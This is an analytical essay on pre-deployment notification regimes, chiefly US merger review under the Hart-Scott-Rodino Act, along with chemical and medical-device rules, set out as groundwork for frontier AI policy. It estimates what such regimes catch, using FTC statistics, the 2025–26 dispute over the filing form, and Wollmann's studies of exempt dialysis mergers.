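# What pre-deployment notification regimes catch: the record in mergers, chemicals and medical devices, and what it predicts for frontier AI models

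## What a notification regime is and how to measure what it catches

A pre-deployment notification regime requires a firm to tell a government agency about a product or transaction before going ahead with it, and usually to wait while the agency reviews it. The United States has such regimes for large mergers (premerger notification), new industrial chemicals (premanufacture notification) and many medical devices (premarket notification). The European Union has a related scheme for chemicals, built around a register. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed similar duties for frontier AI models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time), and some proposals have become law. It is hard to establish how much harm these regimes prevent, partly because agencies can count how often they intervened but not how often they should have.

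Legislatures have tended to adopt these rules after something went wrong. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid strep medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for safety certification of AI models, counts the 60-day limit among the law's weaknesses. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness.

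### Notification, registration and approval

A notification regime requires a firm to tell a regulator before acting, and usually to observe a waiting period. If the regulator wants to stop the firm, it has to intervene before the period ends.

Registration is a duty to enter a product or firm on a regulator's list, with specified information. It need not involve review. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pattern in US law: the registrant supplies information about an activity or holding, often pays a fee, keeps the entry up to date and faces penalties for not registering. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a registry of this kind for frontier models. Developers would report a model before its public release, without needing a license or having to meet a mandatory standard.

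Approval means the firm may not act until the regulator gives permission. *Certified Safe* defines it a little more narrowly, requiring that permission to be based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety.

A regime's legal name is a poor guide to whether it works by registration, notification or approval. Guha and colleagues note that regulators do not clearly separate registration from licensing, and that some "registration" regimes work more like licensing. A better test is the default outcome, meaning what the law lets the firm do if the regulator has not acted by the deadline. The firm can go ahead under a notification rule but must keep waiting under an approval rule. The test hardly applies to pure registration, because the firm's right to sell depends on having filed and nobody has to evaluate the product.

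### Four precedents

US merger control, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department share, is the clearest example of notification. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, companies used to close troubling deals before the agencies had time to study them, and the courts' equitable principles often ruled out unwinding a merger afterwards. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) therefore requires the parties to a large deal to notify the agencies before closing and, in most cases, wait 30 days. If the agencies demand more information, known as a second request, the wait extends until 30 days after both parties have substantially complied. If the wait ends without agency action, the parties may close.

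The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), also from 1976, authorized the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to gather information about chemicals and to control those that pose an unreasonable risk. A company must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. Until 2016, a company could start selling after the 90 days if EPA had raised no objection, according to the law-firm article *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*. Since an amendment that year, EPA has had to make an affirmative finding before manufacture can begin, according to its *The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016). This makes TSCA close to an approval regime.

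The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, aims at a high level of protection for human health and the environment, mainly by making companies produce data. Under Article 5, headed *No data, no market*, a company may not make or sell a substance that requires registration until it is registered. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks each registration file for completeness. According to ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024), its staff confirm that the required data are present but do not assess their quality. Any assessment of whether the data meet the legal requirements comes after registration, in a compliance check.

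The fourth precedent is the 510(k), named after a section of US food and drug law. It spares a medical device the full approval process if the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The law calls the filing a premarket notification, but the maker may not sell the device until the FDA has cleared it, however long that takes. Separately, the maker has to register with the FDA and list its devices, which is registration in the ordinary sense.

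### The intervention rate and the catch rate

The intervention rate is the share of filings that end in a restriction, a changed plan, a withdrawal under pressure or a refusal, and it can be calculated from figures that agencies publish. The figure that matters for safety is the catch rate, the share of harmful cases that the regime stops or makes safer. The catch rate has to be estimated because nobody has a list of all the harmful cases.

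"Harmful" here has to mean harmful in fact, whether or not anyone noticed. If we counted only the mergers that agencies challenged as harmful, every regime would catch 100% of harmful mergers by definition.

For a regime to catch a harmful case, four things have to go right in order.

- **The firm files.** Some harmful cases fall under a threshold or an exemption, and some firms neglect to file or avoid it. In fiscal year 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department received 31 "corrective" merger filings, which arrived after the deals had closed.
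- **The filing contains the telling fact.** This is whatever piece of information would lead a competent reviewer to stop the case, change it or demand more. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, reported EPA's estimate that only about 15% of premanufacture notices included any health or safety test data. Firms can also hide the fact. A Justice Department suit from January 2025, which was still pending when the FTC published its report, accuses the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents in its merger filings and of sometimes not filing at all.
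- **The reviewer notices it in time.** Guha and colleagues worry that an AI registry with loose entry criteria would bury its staff, who would then miss both errors in individual entries and the entries that matter most.
- **The regulator acts effectively.** EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* lists 23 chemicals that the agency kept off the market between June 2016 and April 2025, ten of them in fiscal year 2024. A federal appeals court threw out nine of those ten orders.

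An enforcement action can also change a deal when the agency loses in court. The FTC sued to stop the private equity firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, a maker of coatings for medical devices, and lost. But the suit had prompted the companies to sell part of a competing coatings business, and the FTC considers this a better result for consumers than if it had not sued. That seems fair, although the agency is judging its own work.

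The catch rate is the product of the four shares:

catch rate = (share of harmful cases filed) × (share of those filings with the telling fact) × (share of those facts noticed in time) × (share of those hazards met with effective action)

Each share counts only the cases that got through the previous step, so multiplying the shares does not assume that the steps are independent. A regime that succeeds at each of the four steps 80% of the time catches only 41% of harmful cases.

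Two of the 18 merger enforcement actions that the FTC reports for fiscal year 2025 concerned deals that the parties did not have to notify and had not notified. The formula leaves these out because ordinary antitrust enforcement caught them.

The formula also leaves out deterrence, meaning harmful plans that firms drop or alter before filing because they expect a review. Deterrence is counted as a separate term, and it can account for more of the prevented plans than the review itself. Suppose firms pursue 20 harmful plans and the regime catches 2, while the prospect of review has already led other firms to abandon 20 more. The catch rate is 10%, but the regime has prevented 22 of 40 harmful plans. If a firm trims a deal to fit under the reporting threshold and the deal is still harmful, that counts as a miss rather than deterrence, and it lowers the share of harmful cases filed.

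### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Two regimes each receive 1,000 filings, 20 of them harmful, and each intervenes 30 times. Every harmful case gets filed.

| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases filed | 20 | 20 |
| Of those, filing contains the telling fact | 20 | 4 |
| Of those, reviewer notices in time | 19 | 3 |
| Of those, regulator acts effectively | 18 | 2 |
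| Interventions in harmless cases | 12 | 28 |
| Intervention rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |

The two regimes would look identical in the annual statistics. Regime B's reviewers do more than three times better than chance, since thirty interventions chosen at random would catch 0.6 harmful cases on average and theirs caught two. The form limits B more than the reviewers do. If the reviewers acted on everything in the filings, they would catch 4 harmful cases, or 20%. If the form were improved so that every harmful filing contained the telling fact, the same reviewers would catch 10, or 50%.

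If there were also 20 harmful cases that nobody filed, regime A's catch rate would drop to 45% and regime B's to 5%, but the intervention rate would not change.

An intervention rate does at least set a ceiling on the share of harmful cases a regulator catches, because a regulator cannot catch more harmful cases than it intervenes in. In fiscal year 2025, the merger agencies took 16 enforcement actions on reported deals, against 1,944 deals in which they could have issued a second request, a rate of about 0.8%. The rate is approximate because the FTC counts actions by the year in which they first became public, and some will concern deals filed earlier. If 1% of reported deals were harmful, the agencies could have caught at most about 80% of them. If 5% were harmful, the ceiling would be around 16%. The annual figures don't show what share of reported deals is harmful.

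### Why published counts mislead

Withdrawals are the hardest outcome to interpret, because a firm rarely has to give a reason for withdrawing a filing. By GAO's count, EPA's reviews had led to some action on over 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals by 2005, and more than 1,600 of those actions were withdrawals by the company. Some companies withdrew after EPA signaled that it planned controls. Others withdrew after EPA asked for test data, because they doubted the chemical would sell well enough to recover the cost of testing. EPA's later *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* puts 2,082 notices under the single heading "withdrawn in face of action", which obscures the different motives GAO found.

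Counting withdrawn filings as interventions can change the result a great deal. Of 2,267 chemical reviews that EPA completed between the 2016 amendment and April 2025, 777 ended without restrictions, 1,001 with restrictions and 23 with the chemical kept off the market. In the remaining 466 the company withdrew, and the table doesn't list the reasons. The rate is 45% if withdrawals don't count as interventions and 66% if they do. In principle, the merger agencies have a rule for this. The FTC says it strives to count an abandoned deal only when the agencies' scrutiny had revealed competition concerns, but outsiders have to rely on the agencies to identify those deals.

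A restriction also does not prove that there was a hazard. EPA can restrict a chemical because it lacks the information to judge it. It also uses screening models in place of test data, and it told GAO that these models were more likely to flag a harmless chemical than to pass a harmful one, a belief it based on limited validation studies. If EPA is right, many of its interventions involved chemicals that would have done no damage. That may be a sensible tradeoff, but it makes a high intervention rate weak evidence of a high catch rate.

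Cases that nobody files are mostly invisible. The merger agencies look for them by following the news and trade press and by listening to competitors and customers, and sometimes the parties admit the failure themselves. The 31 corrective filings therefore include only the missed filings that came to light. The FTC notes that the vast majority of its merger enforcement concerns reported deals, but this is equally consistent with harmful deals being reported and with the agencies seldom finding the unreported ones.

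Plans that firms drop before filing leave no record, and they are hard to infer from what firms do afterwards, because firms constantly abandon products for reasons unrelated to review. GAO reported that about 20,000 of the more than 40,000 new chemicals submitted for review went into production. EPA counted 40,151 premanufacture notices up to June 2016 and 14,206 notices that manufacture had begun. By either count, at least half of the chemicals that companies notified never reached the market, most of them without any recorded action by EPA. A few hundred plans abandoned for fear of review would not be noticeable among so many.

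### Evidence that gets round the problem

Better evidence comes from situations in which something other than the regulator's own judgment reveals what would have happened.

One way to measure what a notification regime catches is to compare similar products before and after a change in the law. The comparison picks up the products the regime deters as well as those it catches. But legislatures seldom change one thing at a time. In 2016 Congress ended consent by silence for new chemicals and also introduced a new safety standard, while the number of formal determinations EPA had to make rose about fivefold.

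Exemptions allow a similar comparison within a single period. If a law exempts some deals or products from filing but covers others much like them, differences in their outcomes are a clue to what filing does. The best studies of small US mergers use this method. It requires the exempt and covered groups to be alike, but legislators usually exempt cases because they expect them to be different.

Recalls and injury reports identify misses directly, since they concern products that went through the regime and then did harm. The method suits medical devices because manufacturers and importers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports, as Guha and colleagues describe. It works when the harm is quick and somebody can trace it to a product. A patient's injury can be traced to a defective implant by its serial number, but a case of cancer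 can't be traced that way to a chemical that slightly raises the rate of a common cancer, so a low number of chemical recalls would be weak evidence that the regime misses little.

The last kind of evidence, the same item reviewed under two regimes, is the most direct but rare. In 1993 EPA and the European Union took chemicals for which European law had required test results and compared those results with what EPA's models predicted without them. Because both sides assessed the same chemicals, the comparison helps show what a reviewer can learn from a file with little data, which the second and third shares of the formula represent. GAO reports that accuracy varied with the property being predicted. EPA's methods were likely to identify chemicals that break down slowly in the environment but did less well at identifying those that break down readily. Part of that gap arose because the European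 test measured whether a substance degrades readily, while EPA's model predicted whether it degrades eventually.

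## Screening many filings quickly: merger review in the United States and Europe

US merger reviewers have 30 days for a first look, while reviewers of new chemicals have 90. In fiscal year 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department (DOJ) received about 37 reviewable deals a week. Catching a harmful merger therefore depends almost entirely on the first filing containing the fact that reveals the problem and a reviewer noticing it within the 30 days.

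### A filing from start to finish

The process begins when two companies agree on a deal that exceeds the size thresholds and isn't exempt. The buyer and seller usually each file a form with both agencies, which generally can't publish the filings. *The HSR rollercoaster*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that Washington and Colorado now also require companies to send copies to the state attorney general.

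The form dates from 1978 and has changed little since, apart from thirteen months in 2025 and 2026 when a much longer version replaced it. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), lists what the original form required. The companies identify themselves and describe what is being bought, for how much, and what share the buyer will hold afterwards. They attach annual reports and financial statements and break down their revenue by industry and product. If both earn revenue in the same industry, they list the places where they do so. They also report sales to each other, and the buyer lists its other recent acquisitions in any industry they share.

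The most revealing items are the "4(c) documents", named after their number on the form. These are analyses that the companies' officers or directors wrote or commissioned to evaluate the deal, and that discuss competitors, market shares or markets. Revenue codes can show a reviewer that two firms both sell medical devices, but not that hospitals use each firm's offer to get a lower price from the other. The reviewer may learn that from a board presentation.

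Besides reading the filing, staff telephone customers and competitors and ask the companies to volunteer material such as customer lists and recent strategy papers. Customers are often the best witnesses because they know which supplier they would switch to if the price went up. Complaints from competitors are harder to interpret, since a rival may object because the merger would create a more efficient company.

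If either agency wants to investigate, the two agree on which of them will do it. They call this "clearance", though it allows the agency to investigate and does not approve the deal. The agency can then let the first 30 days run out, end the wait early if the companies have asked for that and staff see no problem, or issue a second request. A buyer who expects a second request sometimes withdraws the filing and submits it again, which gives staff another 30 days.

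Answering a second request takes months. The companies hand over internal emails, pricing data and business plans, agency staff question executives under oath, and economists estimate how the merger would affect prices. Once both companies have complied, the final 30-day wait begins, and the companies and the agency often agree to extend it. When Cintas, which rents out work uniforms, tried to buy its competitor UniFirst for $5.5 billion, the FTC and several states sued on December 2, 2026, two months after both companies had certified compliance, according to Robinson (2026), in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*.

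An agency that still objects has to persuade a federal judge to block the deal. The companies can first abandon or restructure the deal, or settle, usually by agreeing to sell part of the business. The agencies can also challenge a merger after it has closed, but the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) describes such challenges as rare.

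### From 2,006 deals to 16

According to the annual report by the FTC and DOJ, companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal 2025. The agencies subtract 62 in which they had no power to issue a second request, for example because only one side had filed or the deal turned out not to be reportable.

| Stage | Deals | Share of the adjusted total |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,006 | |
| Adjusted total | 1,944 | 100% |
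| One agency obtained clearance to investigate | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement action against a reported deal | 16 | 0.8% |

Nine in ten deals went through at the first stage without either agency opening an investigation, so any harmful deal among those 1,755 was missed unless somebody challenged it afterwards.

Some of the 16 deals in the last row received their second requests in earlier years and are not among the 41 above them, because an enforcement action often becomes public a year or more after the second request. For instance, UnitedHealth agreed to buy Amedisys in June 2023, and the Justice Department sued in November 2024, which falls in fiscal 2025. If most of the 16 came from the 59 second requests of fiscal 2024, the share leading to action would be closer to one in four than to the two in five obtained by dividing 16 by 41.

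Over the ten years to fiscal 2025, the share of deals that drew a second request stayed between 1.6% and 3.0%, and it was lowest in the busiest years. Reported deals more than doubled between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2021, from 1,637 to 3,520, while second requests rose only from 48 to 66. In fiscal 2022, there were 47 second requests and 3,152 reported deals. The extra deals may have been mostly harmless, but staff can run only so many investigations at once. If harmful deals made up their usual share of the extra deals, the agencies caught a smaller proportion of them.

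Filings are climbing again. Robinson puts the preliminary count for fiscal 2026 at 2,555. Preliminary counts run high, though. The monthly figures for fiscal 2025 added up to 2,101, but the agencies' final count was 2,006.

Larger deals drew more scrutiny. Of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, ten led to an investigation and four to a second request. About 1.6% of deals worth less than $1 billion drew a second request, as did none of the year's 611 deals in which the buyer had assets under $500 million. That may be sensible, since a small buyer seldom dominates a market, but some buyers look small only because an investment firm has just created them to make the purchase. The agencies had no sales figures for the buyer in 437 deals, a group that includes newly formed buyers. They investigated 11 of these deals and issued no second requests.

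### What enforcement changed

The 18 enforcement actions of fiscal 2025, including the two against unreported deals, consisted of five lawsuits, five settlements, four deals that the companies restructured and four that they abandoned. By the time the agencies reported, a judge had stopped only one of the deals they sued over, Edwards Lifesciences' purchase of JenaValve. The two were the only companies with clinical trials under way for a device to treat a potentially fatal heart condition. Another suit was awaiting trial, and the other three, including one that the FTC lost, led to smaller or altered deals. Together with the settlements and restructurings, that means 12 of the 18 actions changed a deal without ending it.

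UnitedHealth's purchase of Amedisys shows how that happens. UnitedHealth, already a large provider of home nursing and hospice care, wanted to buy its rival for $3.3 billion. The Justice Department and four states sued, arguing that the deal would end competition that benefited patients, insurers and the nurses who could work for either company. In December 2025 the court approved a settlement under which the companies agreed to sell at least 164 locations in 19 states. According to the FTC and DOJ, that is the largest sale of outpatient healthcare services to resolve a merger challenge.

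The agencies would have heard of this deal without a filing, because UnitedHealth had announced it. The law added a waiting period and the power to demand documents while the companies were still separate. The filing probably matters more for deals that few people outside the industry follow. In June 2025 the FTC required the convenience-store company Alimentation Couche-Tard to sell 35 gas stations as a condition of buying Giant Eagle's stations. The FTC objected to overlaps in 35 local markets across three states, which are easy to miss without a list of what each company sells and where.

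Reviewers also depend on companies to hand over the required material. Amedisys paid a $1.1 million penalty after the Justice Department accused it of falsely certifying that its answers to document requests were complete. Robinson reports a proposed $250 million penalty in the KKR case over altered and withheld documents, with a court deadline of December 22, 2026. The maximum penalty would have been over $650 million.

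Sometimes the companies change the deal after the review is over. In March 2025, the FTC sued over GTCR's purchase of Surmodics. The companies first offered to sell part of the overlapping business in late July, weeks after the deadline for gathering evidence. The FTC asked the judge to disregard the offer because it had not had time to vet it. The judge refused and let the altered deal proceed. A&O Shearman reports that the agencies are now considering whether such late offers should require a new filing.

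### The European Commission's version

The European Commission reviews mergers between companies with large sales both worldwide and within the EU. As in the United States, the companies may not close the deal during the review. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review, or 35 if the companies offer concessions, and a further 90 working days or more for an in-depth one. If it misses a deadline, the law treats the merger as approved, so this is a notification regime under the default-outcome test. The Commission can prohibit a merger without a judge's permission, although the companies can appeal to the EU courts.

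The European filing contains much more than the American one. The companies must define the markets where they overlap, estimate market shares, supply internal documents and give contact details for their main customers and competitors, to whom the Commission then sends questionnaires. They usually discuss drafts with officials for weeks or months before formally filing, so the review takes longer than the official timetable shows. Companies whose merger plainly raises no concern can use a short form, and most notifications do.

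Between 2019 and 2023 the Commission received roughly 350 to 400 notifications a year. It usually opened fewer than ten in-depth reviews a year, about 2% of notifications, which is close to the American rate for second requests. It approved roughly ten to twenty mergers a year on condition that the companies sell a business or make some other concession. It prohibited three mergers in 2019, none in 2020 or 2021, two in 2022 and one in 2023. The Commission later withdrew one of the 2022 prohibitions, after the EU's highest court ruled that it had no authority to review that deal.

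The Commission intervenes, through concessions or prohibitions, in about 4% of notified mergers, five times the American rate of 0.8%. The numbers of cases are much closer, at something like 10 to 20 a year in Europe and 16 in the United States in fiscal 2025. The rates differ mostly because the American thresholds bring in about five times as many deals. A legislature could nearly double its intervention rate by exempting half of the harmless filings, without catching any more harmful mergers.

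Sometimes both authorities review the same merger, and comparing their conclusions can help show whether one of them misses problems. The chip-design software company Synopsys bought Ansys for $35 billion after agreeing with the FTC to sell certain products. According to the FTC and DOJ, the European Commission and the British, Japanese and South Korean authorities also reviewed the merger and concluded that selling those products dealt with their concerns. Competition authorities routinely consult each other on global deals, with the companies' consent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent verdicts would be.

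### How much the first filing should contain

In 2023 the FTC proposed to expand the American form by 34 categories of information. It adopted about twenty of them in October 2024, by a unanimous vote, and the new form took effect on February 10, 2025. The FTC estimated that the average filing would take 105 hours to prepare, up from 37. (The Congressional Research Service gives 68 hours for the new form, which is the size of the increase.)

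The FTC's case was that the old form left reviewers short of facts in the only month when they look at every deal. The law firm McGuireWoods (2024) quotes its complaint of "significant information gaps and asymmetries that have grown over time". Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, emphasized four kinds of information. Companies would have to disclose:

- who could influence the merged company's decisions, including minority investors and the people behind private equity funds;
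- supply relationships, which matter when a company buys a supplier on which its rivals depend;
- products still in development, which earn no revenue and so don't appear in a revenue breakdown;
- acquisitions over the previous five years, which can reveal an investor buying up a market one small competitor at a time.

In January 2025 the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued. On February 12, 2026 Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the new form. The HSR Act lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger may be illegal. Kernodle read this to mean that the benefits of the information must reasonably outweigh its costs, and ruled that the FTC had not shown that they did. The government estimated the costs at about $139.3 million a year in executives' and lawyers' time.

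The FTC had claimed that the new form would catch more illegal mergers and save staff time. But it could not name one illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new form would have stopped, and the agencies had said for years that the old form was "highly effective". As for staff time, the FTC itself estimated that only 8% of reported deals need any further investigation, so companies in the other 92% would pay to complete a longer form with little benefit. Kernodle added that the FTC had not adequately explained why it rejected cheaper options, such as asking for voluntary submissions or writing more targeted second requests.

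The FTC appealed, arguing mainly that the Chamber had no right to sue and that the judge was wrong to demand an actual harmful merger that the new form would have prevented, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2026). The second argument has some force, because a merger that the agencies miss leaves no investigation file, so examples are hard to find. The point about the 92% is also circular. Any harmful merger that reviewers missed because the old form required too little information was never investigated, so it is counted in the 92% that supposedly gain nothing.

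The FTC could still have offered better evidence for the new form. Economists have measured price rises after a number of completed mergers, and the agency could have checked the old filings for some of those to see whether the new questions would have revealed the problem. It also has records of how long its investigations take, so it should have been able to show some evidence that the new form would save time. The Edwards case somewhat weakens the FTC's argument. Edwards announced that purchase in July 2024, before the longer form took effect, and the FTC still identified a problem involving products in trials. Staff can therefore find such problems in other ways, though the case doesn't show that the old form catches them reliably.

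The longer form's costs are modest next to the harm it might prevent. The $139.3 million total comes to about $70,000 for each of the 2,006 deals, in a year when the average reported deal was worth more than $1 billion. A single merger that raised prices by 5% in a market with $2.8 billion in annual sales would cost customers about $140 million a year. Savings to customers would therefore cover the cost of the form if it stopped one additional merger of that kind each year, or fewer if the price rises would have lasted more than a year. The FTC failed to show that it would stop even one.

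Firms seem to have hurried to file before the longer form became compulsory. They reported 213 deals in February 2025, up from 139 a year earlier, but only 75 in March, down from 123. By September the monthly count was 201, the same as a year before, and the annual total fell by only about 1%. The burden evidently moved some filings forward, but there is no sign in this limited evidence that it prevented many deals.

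The figures provide less evidence about the benefits. The share of deals that drew a second request fell from 3.0% in fiscal 2024 to 2.1% in fiscal 2025. This could mean that better filings let staff dismiss harmless deals without a full investigation, which was one of the FTC's aims. It could equally reflect the change of administration in January 2025. The new form also took effect four months into that fiscal year. In March 2026 the agencies asked for public comment on, among other things, how well the form had worked. The public docket showed 55 comments when the comment period closed on May 26, according to the National Law Review's *HSR Form Dispute* (2026).

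Europe's short form suggests a way to address the judge's complaint about the 92%, which is to ask for a lot of information only when the deal has some feature that makes harm plausible, such as a high combined market share. The weakness of this approach is that the companies first decide which form applies, and they do it by defining their own market. The Justice Department has instead kept the burden at the later stage. It now offers a targeted second request, according to Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*. This makes an investigation cheaper for the companies, but it doesn't help catch deals that staff fail to pick out in the first month.

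The old form is back for now because the appeals court refused on March 19, 2026 to keep the longer one in force during the appeal. Companies may use either. When it asked for a pause, the FTC warned that the agencies would "lack critical information during their initial premerger review", as MLex reported. In May the court put the appeal on hold until December 31, 2026, at the FTC's request. The FTC told the court it was considering revisions and aimed to publish any new proposal by the end of the year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026). The Chamber of Commerce objects to the agencies using the rejected form as the starting point for a new one. A&O Shearman expects that a final replacement would not take effect until early or mid-2028, so reviewers may work mainly from the 1978 questions for two more years.

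## Who has to file: mergers below the reporting threshold

Reviewers can screen only the mergers that companies report, and US companies don't have to report most of them. According to Thomas Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, deals worth less than $134 million are now exempt, and some kinds of deal have a much higher limit. The FTC and the Justice Department can still challenge an exempt merger, but they have to find out about it first. In 1975, when the agencies learned of mergers from the press, Senator Philip Hart, a sponsor of the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, warned that "if the Wall Street Journal missed one, so well may the FTC". The agencies are still in roughly that position for mergers below the threshold.

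### Why small deals are exempt

When Congress debated the HSR Act, many legislators believed that only very large mergers could do enough harm to be worth reviewing. The working paper *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann 2020) quotes a witness at a 1975 Senate hearing who warned that a lower limit "would cover literally thousands of transactions" with no significant effect on competition.

The witness had a point, since most mergers are harmless and every filing costs the companies money and the agencies time. A dollar threshold is also easy to apply. The companies know the price of the deal, whereas nobody knows whether it is harmful until someone has looked into it. (Laws on frontier AI models use computing power in a similar way, as a measurable stand-in for risk.)

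A company's price depends on its size, but the harm from buying it depends on how much of its market the buyer already has. Dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, is a $100 billion industry in the United States. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they go to a clinic near home. A town may have two clinics, each worth $3 million to $5 million. If one buys the other, patients there lose all choice, yet the deal is far too small to require reporting.

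### What happened when the threshold rose

In 2001 the main threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million, and since 2005 it has risen with the economy. The 2001 change did not affect which mergers were legal, so economists could use it to study the effect of filing itself. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compares mergers of the size that the change exempted with larger ones that companies still had to report, from 1994 to 2011. Within each group, it separates mergers between companies in the same industry from the rest. A merger boom would have increased mergers in all the groups, and savings on paperwork would have increased newly exempt mergers of both kinds, so the paper looks for an additional increase in newly exempt mergers between companies in the same industry.

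Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and same-industry mergers among them rose sharply. Wollmann (2018), in the *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*, puts the increase at about 324 mergers a year. The result hardly changes when he excludes software companies (about a tenth of the exempt same-industry deals) or deals above $150 million. The target companies in these additional mergers had combined revenue of at least $50 billion over ten years.

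The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) also gives a figure of more than $400 billion for exempt same-industry deals over the whole period. Many of those deals were too small to report even before 2001, so the figure isn't an estimate of the change's effect.

Wollmann reads the increase as evidence that the expectation of a review had deterred companies from buying rivals. This effect appears large compared with the agencies' direct enforcement. Between 1994 and 2011 the two agencies took 825 formal enforcement actions against mergers of all sizes, or about 46 a year. If one in seven of the 324 additional mergers was harmful, the filing requirement had been preventing about as many harmful mergers in this one size range as the agencies acted against in the whole economy.

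Nobody knows whether one in seven is too high or too low, and critics have focused on this uncertainty. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that raising the threshold led to more mergers but argues that Wollmann's study can't show they did any harm. The industry codes Wollmann used are much broader than the markets courts consider. Stapp cites research on price-fixing cases in 19 industries whose codes were supposed to match real markets well. In 16 of them, the industry was at least ten times the size of the market affected by the price-fixing. Two companies with the same code may therefore never compete for a customer.

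Stapp also suggests that companies may have moved toward smaller targets to avoid mistaken enforcement, or because a review is slow and uncertain even when the merger is harmless. This objection is reasonable because the comparison accounts for the burden of paperwork, which falls on all deals, but not for the risk of a long investigation, which falls mainly on mergers between rivals. Some of the 324 were probably harmless deals that the old threshold had discouraged. Wollmann himself wrote that the findings do not on their own favor one threshold over another.

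*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026), a more recent paper from scholars affiliated with the International Center for Law & Economics, compares industries that the 2001 change affected heavily with those it affected less, over the following two decades. The heavily affected industries shifted toward same-industry mergers and toward buyers who made repeated acquisitions, especially in services. This fits Wollmann's account, but the paper also reports a shift toward larger deals, which his account doesn't predict, and finds that changes in industries and labor markets differed sharply between goods and services. These are associations, and national industry data would show little of what happens when the only two clinics in a town merge. To settle whether unreported mergers do harm, researchers need an industry where they can see each local market and what happened to the customers.

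### Dialysis clinics

Dialysis suits this purpose because the US government pays for most of it and keeps records on nearly every clinic and patient. Medicare, the federal health insurance program, also sets most prices, so clinics compete on quality, and any harm from a merger should show up in patients' health.

Wollmann's dialysis study covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership from 1996 to 2017. Companies had to report only about half of them. The FTC prevented around 300, usually by allowing a merger between two chains on condition that they sell the clinics in towns where both operated.

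To compare similar deals, he calculated how much each one would increase concentration in its local market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally between two companies scores 5,000. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, so a merger between two of ten equal companies adds 200 points, and one between two of three equal companies adds about 2,200.

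When companies had to report a deal, the FTC almost never intervened if the deal barely changed concentration, and it forced a sale in close to 90% of the cases that would have produced a highly concentrated market. When the deal was exempt, the FTC almost never intervened, even if one company ended up owning every clinic in the area. Other things being equal, exemption reduced the chance of enforcement by about 90%.

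This is some of the best evidence available on the first step of the catch rate, which is whether a deal has to be reported. If we treat every highly concentrating deal as harmful and assume that half of these deals are exempt, the regime catches about 45% of them. The FTC's reviewers did well on the reported deals but didn't see the exempt half.

After the exempt mergers that greatly increased concentration, annual patient survival fell from 86% to 84%, which means that about one-seventh more patients died each year. The share of patients hospitalized each year rose from 64% to 68%. Survival had been stable before these mergers, which makes it less likely that the buyers were simply picking clinics already in decline.

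Small clinics might also get worse after a chain buys them for reasons unrelated to competition, as earlier research on dialysis had found. Wollmann accounts for this by comparing exempt deals that raised concentration a lot with exempt deals that raised it little, since the clinic gets a new owner in both cases. Among reported deals, he found no link between predicted concentration and quality, presumably because the FTC had already removed the harmful parts of those deals.

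### $2.1 billion against $10 million

Wollmann then estimated what would have happened if companies had had to report every dialysis merger in the period. The calculation has four steps.

1. He estimated how patients choose clinics, for example by distance and quality, and how much it costs a company to improve quality.
2. He applied to the exempt deals the rate at which the FTC had blocked similar reported ones, and assumed that companies would not attempt a deal that the FTC was very likely to block.
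3. He used the model to predict survival at each clinic under the resulting, less concentrated ownership.
4. He converted the additional years of life into dollars using a standard value, and set this against the cost of the additional FTC staff.

The benefits come to about $2.1 billion and the costs to about $10 million. The costs are low partly because the second step assumes deterrence, and the FTC spends nothing on investigating a merger that nobody proposes.

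The $10 million excludes the companies' filing costs, but including them doesn't change the conclusion. A filing on the old form would cost about $38,000 at the hourly cost implied by the government's estimate for the longer merger form. Even if each of the 2,000 or so exempt clinics had needed its own filing, the filings would cost about $76 million, and the benefits would still be more than 20 times the costs.

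The assumption that the FTC would treat small deals as it treats large ones is more doubtful. Second requests did not keep pace when filings surged in fiscal 2021. Wollmann's $10 million pays for additional staff, so the estimate applies when a legislature both lowers the threshold and funds the reviews. Without the funding, the benefits could be much smaller.

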